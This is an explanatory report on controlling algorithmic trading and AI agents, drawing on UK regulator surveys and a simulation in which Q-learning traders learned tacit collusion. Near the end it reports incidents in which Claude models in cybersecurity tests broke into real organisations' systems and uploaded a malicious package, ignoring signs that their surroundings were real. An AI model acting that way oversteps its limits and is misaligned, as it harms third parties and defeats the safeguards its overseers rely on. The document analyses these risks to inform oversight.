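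Borch thinks limits on how much a learning algorithm can invest are important but not enough, because it is hard to choose the right controls for a system whose decisions nobody can explain. This difficulty affects some controls more than others. A £2 million cap on each company's shares works the same way whether a person or a training program produced the trading rule, and so would a comparison of orders going into and out of a router.

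The two imaginary portfolios that could have revealed AXA Rosenberg's error would also work as a test of a neural network. Staff would need to know that the model should rate the oil portfolio as riskier, but not how it calculates the risk.

### How many firms understand their AI?

In the 2024 survey, 34% of the firms that used AI or planned to use it within three years said they had a "complete understanding" of the AI technologies they used, and 46% said they had only a "partial understanding". The Bank and the FCA attributed the partial understanding largely to models that firms had bought from other companies.

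The latest edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), came out on 26 October 2026. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, and DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) report its main results:

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that responded | 118 | 196, of which 105 completed the full survey |
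| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI systems supplied by third parties | 33% | 39% |
| The same, among the systems firms rated most important | 35% | 53% |
| Understanding | 34% complete, 46% partial | 77% have deep knowledge of systems they built, 24% of systems they bought |

The two sets of answers about understanding are worded differently, so they do not show whether understanding improved. The regulators cautioned against comparing the editions directly, because the survey's respondents and scope had changed. But the 2026 figures show a large gap in understanding between systems that firms built and those they bought, and firms now buy more than half of the systems they consider most important. Instead of deep knowledge, 81% of firms relied on their suppliers' assurances and on contracts.

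All of these are firms' opinions of themselves. Asked in 2008, AXA Rosenberg could sincerely have claimed complete understanding of a model it had built in-house. The firms' reported practices may be more telling. A firm is more likely to find a fault by monitoring a system than by having a policy about it, but while 94% of the firms in the full survey had policies or principles on AI, only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and around half reported regular reviews of their systems.

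The 2026 survey also covered AI agents, systems that can carry out multi-step tasks, such as investigating a question and acting on the answer. Of the 105 firms, 80% had deployed some. Most used them to support people's decisions, 46% had agents that could act within predefined rules, and 22% had agents that needed a person's approval for certain actions. Only 2%, or about two firms, had agents that could start and complete actions with little human involvement. No more than 9% expected to use agents for sensitive tasks, such as executing trades, within the next year.

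JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and the hedge fund Bridgewater do not let AI make trading decisions by itself, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). This seems to contradict Borch, who says machine-learned algorithms already decide which shares to buy and when. Most likely, the newspaper and the survey were mainly concerned with newer agents that can handle many kinds of task, whereas Borch means models trained only for trading. A firm could truthfully say that no AI agent makes its trades even if a neural network produces the forecasts behind most of them.

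### Programs that learned to hold back

Learning programs can also harm a market while each appears to behave reasonably. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2021) argued that self-learning trading programs could discover forms of market abuse that nobody had programmed, including tacit collusion, in which competitors keep their profits high without making an agreement.

Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji tested this idea by simulation in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025). Their programs are given an asset's value and trade for profit when the price differs from it. If they buy a lot at once, they push the price up and reduce their profit.

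A small invented example shows why they would gain by colluding. Two programs know that a share priced at £100 is worth £102. The price rises by £1 for every 10,000 shares they buy between them, and both pay the final price. Program A's profit depends on what both do:

| | B buys 5,000 | B buys 7,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A buys 5,000 | £5,000 | £4,000 |
| A buys 7,000 | £5,600 | £4,200 |

Whatever B does, A earns more in that round by buying 7,000. The same is true for B, so two competing programs would each buy 7,000 and earn £4,200. If both held back, they would each earn £5,000. But the situation repeats, so a program that buys 7,000 to gain an extra £600 in one round may lose £800 in every later round in which the other responds by buying 7,000 too.

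The programs in the simulation used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Each kept a table with a score for every order size in every situation, where the situation included the asset's value and its previous price. After each round, the program updated the score of the order it had just placed:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + ρ × best score in the next situation)

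Here α sets how quickly new results replace old ones, and ρ sets how much future profit counts. The programs often chose orders at random at first, but increasingly chose the order with the highest score as they gained experience. They could not send each other messages, and their instructions did not mention collusion. The simulated market also contained people trading at random and a market maker who set the price.

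Dou and colleagues judged the outcome by comparing the programs' profits with two benchmarks:

degree of collusion = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (cartel profit − competitive profit)

In the invented example, two programs that each earned £4,800 would score (4,800 − 4,200) ÷ (5,000 − 4,200) = 0.75. In the simulations, the programs consistently earned more than they would have in competition, and prices reflected the asset's true value less well as a result.

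The programs reached this result in two ways. The first occurred when there was little random trading, so a program could infer from the price that its rival had bought more than usual. The programs learned to respond by placing larger orders for a while, which made buying more than usual unprofitable. Dou and colleagues confirmed this by forcing one program to place a larger order and observing the other's response.

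When there was a lot of random trading, prices revealed too little for this to work, but the programs still earned collusive profits because of a flaw in how they learned. Sometimes a program tried a large order just as random buying pushed up the price, lost money, and gave large orders a low score. It then stopped placing them, so the score was never corrected. After a lucky result, it kept placing large orders until more typical results corrected the score. The effects of bad luck therefore lasted longer than those of good luck, and all the programs ended up trading too cautiously.

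The simulation shows that this kind of collusion is possible, but not that it happens in real markets. Q-learning is much simpler than the methods trading firms use, and the programs needed a huge number of rounds against the same few opponents. In a real market, opponents change their strategies, and a new firm could enter and take the profits the others were leaving. A firm would also hesitate to let a program learn by losing real money, although it could train one in a simulated market first.

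If it did happen, the usual controls would not help. The programs place smaller orders than competitors would, so no limit would block them, and nobody would have a reason to use a kill switch. An audit trail would show several firms buying moderate numbers of shares. The most convincing test would be the one Dou and colleagues used, in which an investigator forces one program to trade more and watches the other's response, but a regulator would need working copies of both firms' programs to run it. Investigators would also have trouble proving an offence under laws that require an agreement or an intention, because the second mechanism involves neither.

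### Is trading a good guide to AI agents?

Several writers have compared trading with other uses of AI. In *Regulating for 'Normal AI Accidents'* (2018), Matthijs Maas argues that some AI systems are complex and tightly coupled enough for normal accident theory to apply to them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, identifies three ways groups of AI agents can fail: miscoordination, conflict and collusion. It uses the Flash Crash as an example of how quickly interacting systems can become unstable.

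Regulators have similar concerns about AI agents in finance. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee considered what might happen if many agents responded to similar information at the same time, and that the Bank warned this could make markets more volatile.

The comparison is strongest when agents act quickly, affect one another and leave little time to correct mistakes. It is weaker for an agent that drafts a report or proposes a software change, because a person has time to review the draft. Such agents are also often easier to stop. Stopping a trading system partway through a hedge can lose money, but stopping an agent that is writing code usually carries no such risk. Stopping one that is moving a company's records between databases, however, might leave the records incomplete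 or inconsistent.

In other respects, trading is easier to control than most work that people might give to agents. Harm in a market can be measured in money, so a dollar limit could have stopped Knight's orders even though nobody knew what SMARS was doing. Simple software can check an order because it has a price and a quantity, but no single number shows how much harm an email or a change to a program could do.

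Software development shows how hard it is to find a substitute. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise. That is encouraging, but a steady share of a larger total still means more faults. If 2% of changes go wrong, doubling the total from 1,000 to 2,000 raises the number of bad changes from 20 to 40.

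Counting reversed changes also misses the mistakes that nobody has found. A study of Knight's software in 2006 would have counted moving the Power Peg counter as a success, because nobody had reversed the change.

Trading also passes through exchanges, which can halt a market, cut off a firm or, as after Goldman's options error, cancel trades. AI agents may send emails, buy goods and edit files on dozens of services, and no single organisation can undo all of that. The company that runs the model can often stop the agent, but not if a user has downloaded the model and runs it independently. In the British survey, three suppliers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. Those suppliers might be able to stop many agents at once, but a fault at one could also disrupt many firms.

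In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the AI developer Anthropic describes four incidents outside financial markets in 2026, in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The repository can delete such a package, but not the copies people have already downloaded.

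Knight had a similar problem in October 2011, when it used test data to trade real shares. In both cases, staff unknowingly let the test and the real world mix. The simplest protection, which requires no understanding of the model, is to try to reach an outside website from inside the test environment before starting, and to cancel the test if the attempt succeeds.

Unlike Knight's quoting system, which could not recognise that its data was out of date, the Claude models came across evidence that their surroundings were real. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted this evidence and pursued their tasks recklessly. It judged the behaviour misaligned, meaning contrary to what their developers want, but found no attempt at concealment. A capable agent could in principle act as an extra safeguard by stopping when something looks wrong, but in these cases the models did not stop.

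Markets also have the advantage of outside investigators. The SEC could compel Knight to hand over emails and records, and the exchanges held their own copies of the orders. The fullest explanation of the four incidents comes from Anthropic, which built the models and knows more about them than anyone else. Its conclusions are unflattering, which makes them more believable. But it also has an interest in how people see its products, and outsiders have no equivalent of the Consolidated Audit Trail where they could look up what an agent did across every service it used. There is some outside scrutiny, however. British government testers reported an incident involving Claude that was not among the four in Anthropic's assessment.
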